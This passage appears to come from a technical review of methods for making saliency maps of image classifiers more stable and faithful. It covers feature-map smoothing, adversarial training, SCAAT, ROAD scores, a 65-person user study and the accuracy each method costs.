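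Their remedy smooths the feature maps inside the network. After the first block of layers, a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter blurs each feature map, a layer of learned weights mixes the blurred maps, and the network adds the result to the originals. Adversarial training then proceeds as usual. They motivate this with a bound for a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x), in which a sharply curved H lets the gradient change quickly. But the gradient of that model is H′(w·x)·w, which is always a multiple of w. Only its size and sign can change, so a heatmap of absolute values looks the same after rescaling. The bound therefore does little to explain why the pattern of a real heatmap shifts.

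In the main comparison, smoothing improved relative output stability over plain adversarial training on all three datasets, though standard networks remained slightly better throughout. Its effect on faithfulness, measured by ROAD score, was mixed. It raised the plain gradient's score on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19 but lowered that of Integrated Gradients on two datasets. Faithfulness can fairly be said to have been preserved on average, but not in every case.

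### What 65 people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain-gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps, made from 20 images and the three kinds of network, on a scale from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind of network each map came from.

| Mean rating | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
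| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| "I trust the model's classification" | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of participants found the smoothed map the most comprehensible, 27% the adversarial one and 15% the standard one. Participants praised maps that matched the object and complained about noise and irrelevant pixels. They could not see what the networks had used, so the study measured the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

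The trust ratings are a little worrying because the maps made people more willing to trust the classifiers that were wrong more often. The images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where adversarial training had lowered accuracy by about ten points. The plain gradient's ROAD scores on these two datasets had barely changed, so greater faithfulness can't explain the extra trust either.

### The cost, and whose decision the map explains

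Adversarial training often reduces accuracy substantially. The loss was 20 percentage points for the ResNet-50 in the twelve-network study and 25 for the ImageNette network of Bhusal and colleagues, even with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. In medical diagnosis, a better heatmap would not justify losses of this size.

Training that targets the map more directly may reduce accuracy less. *SCAAT* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker alter only the pixels with the smallest gradients. It penalises the network for changing its prediction, and shrinks the attacked area for any image that the network then misclassifies. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%, and training took 2.5 times as long.

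Adversarial training raised the maps' faithfulness score from 3.84 to 321. The score is the damage from replacing the most salient regions with random pixels, divided by the damage from replacing the least salient ones. The damage for the least salient regions fell from 0.085 to 0.001, which implies that the damage for the most salient regions stayed at about 0.32. On CIFAR-10, the damage for the most salient regions even fell, from about 0.48 to 0.17. All of the gain therefore came from the network learning to ignore regions with low saliency, which is what the training rewards. This did make the maps more faithful, since a faithful map should leave out only regions that don't matter, but they became no better at finding the regions that do.

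Adversarial training and SCAAT both improve the match between map and network by changing the network. Suppose a hospital wants to know why its X-ray classifier flagged a patient last week. It could train a second classifier adversarially and get a cleaner map of the same scan, but that map would describe the second classifier and be relevant only to decisions the hospital lets that classifier make.
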